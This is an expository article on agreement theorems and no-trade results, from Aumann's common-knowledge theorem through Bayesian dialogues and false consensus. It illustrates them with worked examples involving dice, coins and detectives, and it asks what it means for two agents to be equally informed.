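# Agreement theorems and no-trade results as limits on persuasion between equally informed rational agents

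## What does it mean for two agents to be equally informed?

Agreement theorems are results in probability theory and economics about what rational people can believe once they know one another's opinions. Aumann (1976) proved the founding theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree*. It states that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot hold different probabilities for an event if their opinions are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two such people will reach agreement by taking turns stating their probabilities and revising them. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) extended the idea to markets in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proving that traders who have already divided their risks as well as they can will not trade merely because each has since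 received private news.

Together, these results seem to limit persuasion. If rational people cannot knowingly disagree and will not bet on their differences, then a speaker who knows nothing that the listener does not would seem to have no way to persuade them. Whether that follows depends on what it means for a speaker to know nothing more than the listener. It can mean at least three things, and distinguishing them requires a few formal concepts, all of which can be illustrated with one die.

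### One die, two agents

Someone rolls a fair die out of sight. Each of the six possible results is a *state*, a full description of how things might be. Koessler (2000), in *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors*, takes this definition from the statistician Leonard Savage, who asked that a state leave "no relevant aspects undescribed". An *event* is a set of states, so "the roll is odd" is the event {1, 3, 5}. The event of interest here, "six", is {6}.

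Agent 1 learns whether the roll is odd or even. Agent 2 learns whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Each agent therefore has an *information partition*, a division of the states into cells, and learns only which cell contains the true state. Agent 1's cells are {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}, and agent 2's are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. An agent *knows* an event when the event contains every state in the agent's cell. If a 4 comes up, agent 1 knows that the roll is not a 1, because {2, 4, 6} does not contain 1.

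An agent's probabilities before learning anything are its *prior*. Both agents give each face 1/6, so they have a *common prior*, and any difference in their later opinions must come from a difference in what they have learned. The economist John Harsanyi argued that agents should always have a common prior because, as Aumann reports the argument, people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. After learning its cell, an agent uses Bayes' rule to compute its *posterior*, dividing the probability that the event and the cell both occur by the probability of the cell. When agent 1 hears "even", its posterior for a six is (1/6) ÷ (1/2) = 1/3. When agent 2 hears "high", its posterior is also 1/3.

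If the agents now tell each other everything, then after a roll of 4 they both know that the number is even and high. That leaves {4, 6}, so the probability of a six is 1/2. Doing the same for every roll gives a new partition with cells {1, 3}, {2}, {5} and {4, 6}. This partition is the agents' *pooled information*, technically called the *join*. It is the coarsest partition that refines both originals, and Milgrom and Stokey describe it as conveying all the information in the separate partitions "but no more".

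| Roll | Agent 1's cell | Agent 1's probability of six | Agent 2's cell | Agent 2's probability of six | Pooled cell | Pooled probability of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 3, 5} | 0 | {1, 2, 3} | 0 | {1, 3} | 0 |
| 2 | {2, 4, 6} | 1/3 | {1, 2, 3} | 0 | {2} | 0 |
| 3 | {1, 3, 5} | 0 | {1, 2, 3} | 0 | {1, 3} | 0 |
| 4 | {2, 4, 6} | 1/3 | {4, 5, 6} | 1/3 | {4, 6} | 1/2 |
| 5 | {1, 3, 5} | 0 | {4, 5, 6} | 1/3 | {5} | 0 |
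| 6 | {2, 4, 6} | 1/3 | {4, 5, 6} | 1/3 | {4, 6} | 1/2 |

When a 2 comes up, the agents disagree even though neither has made a mistake. When a 4 comes up, they agree on 1/3, but their combined evidence supports a different probability. So agreement doesn't show that two people have fully used their combined knowledge.

### Knowing what the other knows

Each agent also knows what kind of thing the other has learned, but not its content. Aumann makes this assumption explicit and argues that it does not restrict the model, because a full description of a state already includes what each agent learns in it.

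Suppose again that a 4 comes up, and consider the event "the roll is not a 1". Both agents know it, so it is *mutual knowledge*. But agent 1 cannot rule out a 2, and if the roll were a 2, agent 2 would have heard "low" and could not have ruled out a 1. Agent 1 therefore does not know that agent 2 knows the event. Similarly, agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows it, because agent 2 cannot rule out a 5, which would have left agent 1 with {1, 3, 5}.

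An event is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann gave a finite test for this. It starts with the states that agent 1 considers possible, adds every state that agent 2 would consider possible in any of those, then returns to agent 1, and continues until no new states appear. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains the resulting set. After a roll of 4, the set starts as {2, 4, 6} and the next step expands it to all six numbers, so the only common knowledge about the roll is that it is a number from 1 to 6.

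The sets this procedure produces are the cells of the *meet*, or finest common coarsening, which is the most detailed partition whose cells never split a cell of either agent's partition. The meet describes what is common knowledge between the agents, whereas the join describes what they would know if they shared all their information. In the die example, nothing about the roll is common knowledge. The agents' matching probabilities of 1/3 are not even mutual knowledge, since agent 1 thinks that agent 2's probability may be 0 (if the roll is a 2) and agent 2 thinks the same of agent 1's (if it is a 5).

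Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, give an equivalent definition that is closer to ordinary life. An event is self-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone knows it has. Anything that follows from a true self-evident event is common knowledge. Public announcements are the usual example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives at class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one of them says so aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

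An announcement of this sort can matter a good deal, as a puzzle in the same encyclopedia entry shows. In its simplest version, two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, which both already knew, and says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped her face. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and reached for a napkin. Both wipe their faces at the second ring. Neither diner learned anything new about the faces from the announcement itself, but it changed what each knew about the other's knowledge, and so what each believed about her own face.

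### Updating without error

The agents in these examples practise *exact Bayesian updating*, which means they condition on all their information by Bayes' rule, without error or effort, and have already worked out every logical consequence. This last property, *logical omniscience*, is built into the partition model. An agent knows an event when their cell lies inside it. A cell that lies inside one event also lies inside any event containing the first, so the agent knows everything that follows from what they know. A mathematical truth holds in every state, so every agent knows every theorem that anyone will ever prove, as well as simple facts such as 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13.

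Koessler concludes that agents left to themselves "cannot learn by thinking". They change their minds only when a message or an observation arrives. He adds that partitions require agents to know both what they know and what they do not know. The second requirement is severe, and he cites a result from Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson that the knowledge of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can satisfy the others but not this one. The list of states must also be complete from the start, so that nothing can happen that an agent had not allowed for. Koessler therefore thinks the model suits what Savage called a "small world", such as the roll of a die. Most questions on which people try to persuade each other are not small worlds.

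Partitions are a modelling choice, and agreement results do not require them. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) derives an agreement theorem from conditional probabilities, without partitions, knowledge operators or the usual common prior. But partitions make it easy to see what "equally informed" might mean.

### Three ways to be equally informed

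Two agents can have the same evidence from the start, which in the model means that their partitions are identical. If both agents in the example instead learn only whether the roll is odd or even, they hold the same cell whatever comes up. With a common prior, they put the same numbers into the same formula, so they agree before either has spoken. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) includes this case as the trivial first step of a longer proof, where consensus is immediate "because both agents have the same information".

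Identical partitions require more than the same evidence about the topic, though. The join and the meet of two identical partitions are both that partition, so everything one agent knows is common knowledge between them. The students waiting for their instructor do not meet this condition before one of them speaks, because they have the same evidence about the instructor but lack evidence about each other. Two colleagues who read a report in separate offices also fail to meet it if either has any doubt that the other has read the report.

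Agents who begin with different partitions can also arrive at the same evidence by telling each other everything, which leaves both with the join of their partitions. After a roll of 4, this raises both agents' probabilities from 1/3 to 1/2. They are now equally informed, but only because their messages contained new information.

Full disclosure requires more than an exchange of opinions. Aumann gives the example of two people who regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely and toss it once each, in private. One gets heads and the other tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. If they state these numbers, and each knows that the other tossed once, each can infer the other's result and both move to 1/2. If each instead makes four tosses without knowing how many the other made, and one gets three heads and the other gets one, their probabilities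 are again 2/3 and 1/3. But now neither can infer the other's results from the stated number, since a single toss would have produced the same one. Sharing all eight results would move both directly to 1/2. Stating only their probabilities gives them reason to revise somewhat, but Aumann does not think it clear that one round would make them equal. In their 1982 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that even when two people's probabilities have become common knowledge, they may have settled on a different number from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly, although such cases are rare.

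How much there is to disclose also depends on the question. In the 2023 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call an agent an expert on an event if nothing in the pooled information would change that agent's belief about it. Agent 1 is an expert on whether the roll is even, because what only agent 2 knows about the roll has no bearing on that question.

Finally, two people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose both agents receive the same two slips of paper about the roll, one reading "even" and the other "high". One agent combines them, sees that only 4 and 6 remain, and says the probability is 1/2. The other has read both slips but has so far used only the first, and says 1/3. The partition model cannot represent this difference, because it puts both agents in the cell {4, 6}, where exact updating gives 1/2.

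According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert gives each person a "smooth-reasoner counterpart", an imaginary agent who draws every logical conclusion from what the person knows, with no limits of time or memory. The counterparts of the two people with the slips agree completely, so the people themselves disagree only because one has reasoned further than the other. The slower one will catch up in a moment when there are only two slips, but may never do so with a long proof or a roomful of medical records.

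The three classic theorems all concern agents with different information, so none is about equally informed agents in any of these senses. Aumann stresses that his two people may base their posteriors on "quite different information". Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's speakers start from different partitions, and Milgrom and Stokey's traders hold different posteriors because each has received private news. These researchers all ask how much agreement survives differences in information, and those differences are what make their answers surprising. Equal information is a limiting case in which identical partitions, a common prior and exact updating immediately imply agreement, without the assumption, central to Aumann's theorem, that opinions are common knowledge. Any limit on persuasion between equally informed agents therefore needs its own derivation from different assumptions, the most important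 of which is exact updating.

### Persuasion and disagreement

*Persuasion* here means a change in the listener's belief caused by the speaker's message. The message may be a plain report of fact or a misleading one, and the listener may move towards the truth or away from it. *Disagreement* is a difference between two agents' probabilities for the same event. Either can occur without the other, though people often try to persuade those who disagree with them.

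When a 4 comes up in the original example, both agents put the probability of a six at 1/3, so they agree. Agent 1 then says "it's even", which persuades agent 2 to raise the probability to 1/2.

For the reverse case, suppose agent 2 starts out convinced that the die is loaded, with a six twice as likely as any other face. Agent 2's prior is then 2/7 for a six and 1/7 for each other face, while agent 1 still thinks the die is fair. After both read the two slips, agent 1 gives a six a probability of 1/2, and agent 2 gives it (2/7) ÷ (3/7) = 2/3. They disagree even though they have the same evidence and have both updated on it correctly. Agent 1 can repeat that the number is even and high, but agent 2 has already taken that into account and stays at 2/3.

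In the earlier case with a fair die and a common prior, one agent had read both slips but used only one. The remark "that leaves 4 and 6" is enough to raise that agent's probability from 1/3 to 1/2, even though it adds no information to what was on the slips.

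## Why can people with a common prior not knowingly disagree?

Suppose that two agents have a common prior and that, at the true state, it is common knowledge that agent 1 assigns probability q₁ to an event E and agent 2 assigns it q₂. Aumann's theorem is that q₁ = q₂. He published it "with some diffidence" because he thought it mathematically trivial once one had the right framework, and the proof does rest on a fact about averages.

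Two agents with different information partitions are like two ways of sorting the same pupils into classes. Suppose a school sorts its pupils by age, and a third of the pupils in every class walk to school. Then a third of the whole school walks, whatever the class sizes. If the head teacher re-sorted the same pupils by surname, it would be impossible for half the pupils in every new class to walk to school, because then half of the whole school would walk.

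### The proof

Let P be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Aumann's finite test for common knowledge produces this set. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains P. So if it is common knowledge that agent 1 gives E probability q₁, agent 1 must do so at every state in P, including states that both agents know are not the true one.

P consists of whole cells from agent 1's partition. Call them K₁, K₂ and so on. In each cell Kⱼ, agent 1's posterior is q₁, so by Bayes' rule

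p(E and Kⱼ) ÷ p(Kⱼ) = q₁, and therefore p(E and Kⱼ) = q₁ × p(Kⱼ).

Adding these equations over all the cells in P gives

p(E and P) = q₁ × p(P).

So q₁ is the prior probability of E given P. But P also consists of whole cells from agent 2's partition, so the same addition gives p(E and P) = q₂ × p(P). The agents have the same prior, so p(E and P) and p(P) are the same numbers in both equations, and q₁ = q₂. The only other requirement is that every cell has a positive prior probability, so that the conditional probabilities are defined.

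The argument requires P to consist of whole cells for both agents at once, and the endless chain of "I know that you know" guarantees this. Each link requires the event to contain every cell of one agent that overlaps the states included so far, because that agent might be in any of those cells. The set of included states stops growing only when no cell of either agent lies partly inside and partly outside it. If the chain stops sooner, P may contain only part of an agent's cell, and the addition no longer works for that agent.

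### When each knows the other's opinion

Aumann gave an example in which two agents know each other's probabilities and still disagree. The four states a, b, c and d are equally likely. Agent 1 learns whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}, and agent 2 learns only whether it is d. The event E is {a, d}, and the true state is a.

| State | Agent 1's cell | Agent 1's probability of E | Agent 2's cell | Agent 2's probability of E |
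|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | {a, b} | 1/2 | {a, b, c} | 1/3 |
| b | {a, b} | 1/2 | {a, b, c} | 1/3 |
| c | {c, d} | 1/2 | {a, b, c} | 1/3 |
| d | {c, d} | 1/2 | {d} | 1 |

Agent 2 knows that agent 1's probability is 1/2, because it is 1/2 in every state. Agent 1 knows that agent 2's probability is 1/3, because agent 1 knows the state is a or b, and agent 2's probability is 1/3 in both. So they disagree, and each knows the other's probability.

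But agent 2 cannot rule out state c. In that state, agent 1 would have the cell {c, d} and could not tell whether agent 2's probability was 1/3 or 1. Agent 2 therefore does not know that agent 1 knows agent 2's probability. The theorem does not apply because that probability is not common knowledge.

In the proof's terms, P contains all four states, and agent 2's probability varies across it. It is 1/3 on a cell with probability 3/4, and 1 on a cell with probability 1/4. These average to 1/2, which is agent 1's probability. With a common prior, the two agents' average probabilities over P always match. If their probabilities are common knowledge, they do not vary across P, so each agent's probability equals the average and the two must be equal. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) derives a version in which approximate common knowledge still rules out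 large disagreements.

It can even be common knowledge that two people disagree, as long as their exact probabilities are not common knowledge. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey*, give an example that amounts to a coin toss whose result only agent 2 has seen. Agent 1's probability of heads is 1/2, and agent 2's is either 0 or 1. This is common knowledge, so it is also common knowledge that the two probabilities differ, but agent 1 does not know which is higher. The direction of a disagreement cannot be common knowledge, because if agent 2's probability were lower than agent 1's throughout P, the averages could not match.

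### The coin tosses

In Aumann's coin example, two people with opinions of 2/3 and 1/3 can infer each other's results only if each knows how often the other tossed. Someone who starts by treating every bias as equally likely assigns heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, so one head in one toss and three heads in four both give 2/3. The probability based on their pooled results therefore depends on how often each tossed. It is 1/2 if both tossed once or both tossed four times. If the person whose opinion is 2/3 tossed four times and the other tossed once, the pooled result is three heads in five, which gives 4/7. The reverse case gives 3/7.

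These two people still disagree after one exchange of opinions if, say, each was equally likely to get one toss or four, independently of the other, and both know this. Suppose the first person has tossed three heads and a tail, and hears "one third". Judging by those four tosses, a single toss by the second person would land tails with probability 1/3, while four tosses would produce exactly one head with probability 8/63. The odds are therefore 21 to 8 that the second person tossed once. The first person's estimate would be 4/7 if the second person tossed once and 1/2 if the second person tossed four times, and weighting these by the odds gives 16/29, or about 0.55. If the second person has tossed one head and three tails, they reach 13/29, or about 0.45, by the same reasoning.

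The two have moved closer but still disagree. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the estimates that became common knowledge were the ones they held before hearing each other. When they announce their new estimates, each can work out that the other tossed four times, since a single toss would have led to a different estimate. Both then move to 1/2.

### From opinions to decisions

The proof relies on one property of conditional probability. If an event has the same probability in each of several mutually exclusive cases, it also has that probability given only that one of the cases holds. Decisions can have this property too, and Savage called it the *sure-thing principle*. In his example, which Samet (2022) quotes in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win the next presidential election, and also if he knew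 the Republicans would. He should therefore buy it even without knowing who will win.

Jonathan Cave (1983) and Michael Bacharach (1985) independently used the sure-thing principle to extend Aumann's theorem. Suppose two agents follow the same decision rule, and the rule satisfies the principle. If their planned actions are common knowledge, the actions must be the same. The proof follows Aumann's but needs no arithmetic. If the rule prescribes action x in every one of agent 1's cells within P and action y in every one of agent 2's, then it prescribes both x and y for P as a whole. One rule cannot prescribe two different actions for the same information, so x and y are the same.

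Bonanno and Nehring retell a story that Aumann credited to Bacharach. Two detectives, Alice and Bob, trained at the same police school and would reach the same conclusion from the same clues. They investigate a murder separately, under orders not to share information. The night before they must report, they meet in a locker room and tell each other whom they plan to arrest, but nothing about their clues. Once both plans are common knowledge, the detectives must be planning to arrest the same person.

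If their rule violated the sure-thing principle, the detectives could knowingly disagree. Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum showed this in 1990 with a different pair, Maigret and Columbo, who have three suspects, A, B and C. Their rule is to arrest the culprit if they know who it is. If they have cleared exactly one suspect, they arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and if they have cleared nobody, they arrest nobody. Everyone knows that Columbo has cleared either B or C, but Maigret doesn't know which, and has no clues of his own. Columbo will arrest A in either case and Maigret will arrest nobody, so they openly disagree even though they follow the same rule.

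The rule violates the sure-thing principle once the full description of a state includes which suspect Columbo has cleared. The cases where he has cleared B and where he has cleared C are then mutually exclusive, and the rule requires arresting A in each case but arresting nobody when it is unclear which case holds. The rule seems to satisfy the principle if this information is left out, because "not B" and "not C" are both true if A is guilty.

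Moses and Nachum also objected, more generally, that the sure-thing principle concerns what an agent would do knowing only P, but in a partition model no agent can simply know less than usual. An agent who always learns whether a die roll is odd or even is never without that information, so it is unclear what a rule for acting without it would describe. Tarbush (2013), in *Agreeing on Decisions*, answers that the principle concerns what the agent would do if she secretly knew less while everyone else still believed she had her usual information. With such hypothetical states added to the model, Tarbush recovers the theorem.

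In *Agreeing to Disagree: The Non-Probabilistic Case*, Samet (2010) avoids the hypothetical by comparing two people. If Bob knows that Alice knows everything he does, and knows what she has decided, he should decide the same. Samet also requires this to hold if a third detective joins them who never knows more than either of the others. Suppose this detective knows only what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. If their decisions are common knowledge, he knows both decisions and knows that both colleagues are at least as well informed as he is. He must therefore copy each of them, which is possible only if they have decided the same thing. In the 2022 paper, Samet proved that agreeing to disagree is impossible exactly when an extended form of the sure-thing principle holds.

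This objection does not apply to Aumann's original version, because the prior determines the probability of E given P even if no one could ever know only P.

### How much must the agents share?

People who respect each other's opinions often disagree openly, and Aumann thought this might be evidence, though not conclusive evidence, against the common prior. Lederman (2014) argues in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that the problem may instead be another assumption in Aumann's model, that the agents have common knowledge of what their shared prior is.

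In Lederman's counterexample, two agents, Evens and Odds, assign probabilities to a number from 1 to 6 being even. Evens learns whether the number is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6} and treats all six numbers as equally likely, so her probability is always 1/2. Odds learns whether the number is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). When it is low, he also starts from equal probabilities and gets 1/3. When it is high, he starts from a prior that makes 5 four times as likely as any other number, which gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 4 + 1), or 1/3 again. Both agents' probabilities are therefore common knowledge.

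Suppose a 1 comes up. Evens and Odds then have the same prior, both know that they do, and both have updated correctly, yet they openly disagree. Odds cannot rule out a 3, and if a 3 had come up, Evens could not have ruled out a 4, where Odds would have the other prior. So it is not common knowledge that they share a prior. Aumann's model also makes it common knowledge that both agents update by Bayes' rule, that they know what they know, and that what they have learned is true. Lederman constructs similar counterexamples for each of these three assumptions.

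In other respects, the theorem holds under weaker assumptions than Aumann made. His proof uses the prior only within P, so it should not matter if two people's priors differ elsewhere. Yang and Brandenburger make this precise by giving each agent a family of conditional probabilities, one for each piece of information in a given collection, linked by the chain rule of probability. Instead of sharing a prior, the two agents must have the same probabilities given the information that plays the part of P.

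In one example, Alice initially divides her probability equally between states a and b, while Bob divides his equally between c and d, so their priors do not overlap. But given {a, b}, to which Bob initially gave probability 0, both regard a and b as equally likely. If the state is a, it is common ground that each gives it a probability of 1/2.

Yang and Brandenburger also replace knowledge with certainty, meaning a probability of 1, which may be mistaken. In return, they require agents to be certain of their own probabilities and able to condition on anything they are certain of. If agents cannot condition in this way, two of them can be commonly certain that they disagree. It is an open question whether the theorem holds when agents are not certain of their own probabilities.

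### What the theorem leaves open

Aumann's theorem applies only once people's probabilities are common knowledge, so it does not predict that they will agree. Their probabilities can become common knowledge if they tell each other their opinions and trust what they hear. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, found that for some events a shared opinion cannot be common knowledge unless it is 0 or 1. Suppose two firms each know only whether they made a profit, and all four combinations are possible. When firm 1 is profitable, it assigns probability 0 to the event that firm 1 made a loss and firm 2 a profit. Since nothing about the results is common knowledge, a commonly known probability would have to be 0 in every state, including the one in which the event happens, which is impossible. Until the firms communicate, their opinions about this event therefore cannot be common knowledge.

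Agents can also agree on a probability that leaves out information they hold between them. If the four combinations of results are equally likely, each firm gives a probability of 1/2 to both having the same result, whatever its own result. This agreement is common knowledge, so repeating the number would not change it. But if the firms told each other their results, both would know whether the results matched.

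Agreement can also take people further from the truth. In an example from Bonanno and Nehring, two scientists initially give a false proposition a probability of 75%. After different experiments, one raises the estimate to 12/14 (about 86%) and the other lowers it to 15/21 (about 71%). They then exchange estimates and come to agree on 7/9 (about 78%). Neither has made a mistake, but their evidence happened to be misleading.

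Agents can still change each other's probabilities by announcing them, even when each already knows the other's. In Aumann's four-state example, agent 1 starts with a probability of 1/2 for E and agent 2 with 1/3, and each knows the other's number. If agent 2 says "one third", it becomes common knowledge that the state is not d. If agent 1 then still says "one half", agent 2 can also rule out c, because at c agent 1 would now know that E is false and would say "zero". That leaves a and b, so agent 2 moves from 1/3 to 1/2.

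## How does exchanging opinions lead to agreement?

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how people's opinions can become common knowledge through a simple kind of conversation, the *Bayesian dialogue*. Two people with a common prior take turns stating their probability for an event.

1. The speaker states a probability, based on everything they know so far.
2. The listener works out what the speaker would have said in each state, and discards the states in which it would have been a different figure.
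3. The listener computes a new probability from the remaining states and becomes the speaker.

When the die in the earlier example shows a 4, agent 1 knows only that the roll is even, and agent 2 knows only that it is high. Agent 1 says "one third". After an odd roll agent 1 would have said "zero", so agent 2 discards the 5, keeps the 4 and the 6, and answers "one half". If the roll were a 2, agent 2 would have worked that out from agent 1's first answer and said "zero", so agent 1 discards the 2 and also says "one half". Both agents now give the probability they would have given if they had shared all their information.

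In the second step, the listener infers what the speaker has seen and revises their estimate accordingly, rather than compromising as in haggling, so the new estimate may even go past the speaker's. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) follows the two scientists in Bonanno and Nehring's example email by email. The one who starts at 71% reads the other's estimate of 86% and moves to 15/17, or about 88%. From the other's second email, the first scientist learns that one of the remaining states is impossible and moves down to 78%, which is already the other's estimate.

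### Why the conversation ends

*Rational Dialogs* (Polemarchakis, 2016) gives a short proof that uses a table. Each row is one of agent 1's cells and each column is one of agent 2's, so agent 1 knows which row contains the true state and agent 2 knows which column does. For the die, the rows are "odd" and "even" and the columns are "low" and "high". When agent 1 states a figure, both agents can strike out every row in which agent 1 would have stated a different one. When agent 2 speaks, they can do the same with the columns. Both agents hear the same statements and know the table, so the part that remains is always common knowledge.

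Suppose both agents have spoken at least once, and agent 1 now states a figure that strikes out no rows. Agent 1 would then state the same figure in every remaining row. Agent 2's last figure also holds in every remaining column, because the agents struck out the other columns when agent 2 stated it and nothing has changed since. The remaining rows cover the whole remaining table, as do the remaining columns, so by the averaging argument behind Aumann's theorem, both figures equal the probability of the event given that table. The two agents therefore agree. Neither can strike out anything more after that, so they repeat the same figure forever. Because the table is finite, the agents must eventually reach this point, and the table's size limits how long it can take.

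An infinite table may never run out of rows and columns, so the two people may agree only in the limit. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* restates a 1984 theorem of Nielsen's that covers this case. In the argument, each person's successive probabilities form a *martingale*, a sequence in which the current value is always the average of the values that could come next. Probabilities behave this way because anyone who expects to be at 60% tomorrow, on average, should be at 60% today. Doob's convergence theorem guarantees that a martingale confined between 0 and 1 converges to a limit with probability 1, so each person's opinion settles. Each has heard everything the other said, so each knows both limits. Given that the limits are q₁ and q₂, the event's probability is q₁ under one person's prior and q₂ under the other's. If they share a prior, q₁ and q₂ must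 be equal.

The same paper also allows for mishearing. If each figure is heard with a random error whose variance is at most ε, the mean squared gap between the two final opinions about a yes-or-no event is at most √ε. This bound is fairly loose, since errors of about one percentage point make ε 0.0001, and the typical final gap could still be as large as ten points.

People may need even longer to agree if their messages carry less information than a probability. *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (Crescenzi, 2022) describes three people who each name a hidden number once they know it and otherwise say only "I don't know". The number can be any positive whole number, and in this case it is 4. All three say "I don't know" in each of infinitely many rounds. Every round lets at least one of them distinguish more of the possibilities, but at the end nobody knows the number. They need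 a second infinite series of rounds before one of them works it out and tells the others. Crescenzi is exploring what is possible in principle, not giving practical advice. For groups, the results also require that everyone can reach everyone else, at least through intermediaries, and that people reply to those who send them messages. Like the original procedure, they assume that everyone reports truthfully.

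### Agreeing too soon

Two people can settle on the same opinion without using everything they know between them. Suppose Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private, then tell each other how likely they think it is that their numbers match. Each says "one sixth" whatever they rolled, so neither learns anything, and repeating the exchange never changes their opinions, even though sharing their rolls would settle the question.

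Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a false consensus and give a version with two coins. It happens because each person's information is worthless alone but decisive when combined with the other's. They prove that false consensus cannot happen when the two people's information is independent given the answer, as with two medical tests whose errors are unrelated. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, each test is right 80% of the time, and two doctors have each seen a positive result from a different test on the same patient. Each doctor starts with a 4/5 probability that the patient has the disease. When the first doctor announces this estimate, the second infers that the other test was also positive and answers 16/17, and the first then agrees.

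Kong and Schoenebeck measure the value of information by how much it reduces uncertainty about the answer. When the two people's information is independent given the answer, its combined value is at most the sum of the separate values. So once neither person has anything useful to add alone, pooling their information won't help either. In the dice example, the separate values are zero but the combined value is positive.

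People can also reach agreement after sharing only part of their information. *A Note on Prediction Markets* (2017) gives an example in which two experts forecast a quantity that may be positive or negative. One sees a random number. The other sees that number multiplied by the quantity, plus some noise. If the two numbers they see have the same sign, the quantity is probably positive. But when the experts exchange forecasts, each learns only the size of the other's number, not its sign. If the first expert sees 1 and the second sees 2, their pooled information would centre the forecast on +1. After exchanging forecasts, however, both experts think values around +1 and −1 are equally likely.

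Polemarchakis found that the outcome can depend on who speaks first and on what people hear before they start. An example adapted from two of his shows both effects. Agent 1 learns a letter and agent 2 learns a number. The possible combinations are A1, A2, B1, B2 and B3, all equally likely, and the event is that the combination is A1 or B2. The actual combination is A1.

If agent 1 goes first, she says "one half". She would have said "one third" with a B, so agent 2 infers that she has an A. Since his own number is 1, he is now certain of the event, and his answer makes her certain too. If agent 2 goes first, he also says "one half", but agent 1 learns only that his number is not 3. She would now say "one half" with either letter, so he learns nothing from her reply, and they both stay at 1/2.

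They also get stuck there, no matter who begins, if someone first announces that the combination is not B3, which both of them already knew. In the story of the messy diners, a public announcement of something everyone knew allowed the diners to work out the truth, but here it prevents the two people from doing so.

These failures depend on exact ties. Alice says "one sixth" after every roll only because Bob's die is perfectly fair. If it were slightly loaded, so that each face had a different probability, Bob could work out her number from the probability she stated. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that if the common prior is chosen at random, then with probability 1 a single step of the procedure brings both people to the opinion they would have reached by sharing all their information.

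This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because people make dice and coins fair on purpose and many real questions have similar symmetries. It also relies on people stating exact figures. If the die is very slightly loaded and Alice rounds to the nearest percentage point, she will say "17%" whatever she rolled, and Bob will again learn nothing.

### Sudden agreement

Ties also let two people disagree openly for a long time and then suddenly agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number n, two people can repeat the same conflicting figures for n − 1 steps and agree at step n. The opening figure may reveal nothing. Each conflicting figure after it rules out some states, but neither person's figure changes until the last step.

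Their 2023 paper, *Rational Dialogues*, gives an example of how this can happen. The example is equivalent to drawing one of 80 cards, each marked "yes" or "no" and laid out in a table. Agent 1 learns the card's row and agent 2 learns its column. They then discuss the probability that the card is a "yes", and the figures run 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Agent 1's first probability |
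|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 yes, 3 no | none | 24 no | 9/36 = 1/4 |
| Row 2 | none | 3 yes | 9 no | 3/12 = 1/4 |
| Row 3 | 24 no | 8 yes | none | 8/32 = 1/4 |
| Agent 2's first probability | 9/36 = 1/4 | 11/11 = 1 | 0/33 = 0 | |

The card is a "yes" from the top left box. Agent 1 says "one quarter", as agent 1 would in any row, so agent 2 learns nothing and also says "one quarter". Agent 2 would have said "one" in column 2 and "zero" in column 3, so agent 1 learns that the card is in column 1. Agent 1 already knows it is in row 1, which leaves 9 yes cards and 3 no cards, so agent 1 says "three quarters". In row 3, agent 1 would have had only the 24 no cards left and would have said "zero", so agent 2 rules out row 3 and also says "three quarters".

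Both agents have tripled their probability without new outside evidence. When they both said "one quarter", their agreement was not common knowledge, because agent 1 could not yet rule out column 3, where agent 2 would have said "zero".

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis built the example backwards. They began with the top left box, where both agents would say 3/4. They then added the 24 no cards below it, which lower agent 2's figure for that column to 1/4. Finally, they added one column of only yes cards and another of only no cards, with just enough in each to bring every row to 1/4. Agent 2 therefore learns nothing from agent 1's opening figure. Once agent 2 states a figure other than 0 or 1, that rules out both extra columns, and the shorter conversation begins. Each further layer added in the same way puts another figure at the start of the conversation.

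A larger table from the same paper, with five rows and five columns, produces the alternating opinions 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. Agent 1 says 3/4 every time, and agent 2 says 1/4 twice before agreeing. Representing the table with whole numbers of cards takes 3,280 cards, and only 36 of them lead to this conversation, so both agents would have given it a probability of about 1% beforehand.

### The expert who never moves

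In the larger example, agent 1 is an expert in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's sense, because nothing agent 2 knows would change agent 1's probability. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that in a conversation with an expert, the other person's opinion can follow any path before the two agree, as long as it never reaches 0 or 1 before then. They compare this to Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates knows the answer but someone like Protagoras may move further away from it before accepting it.

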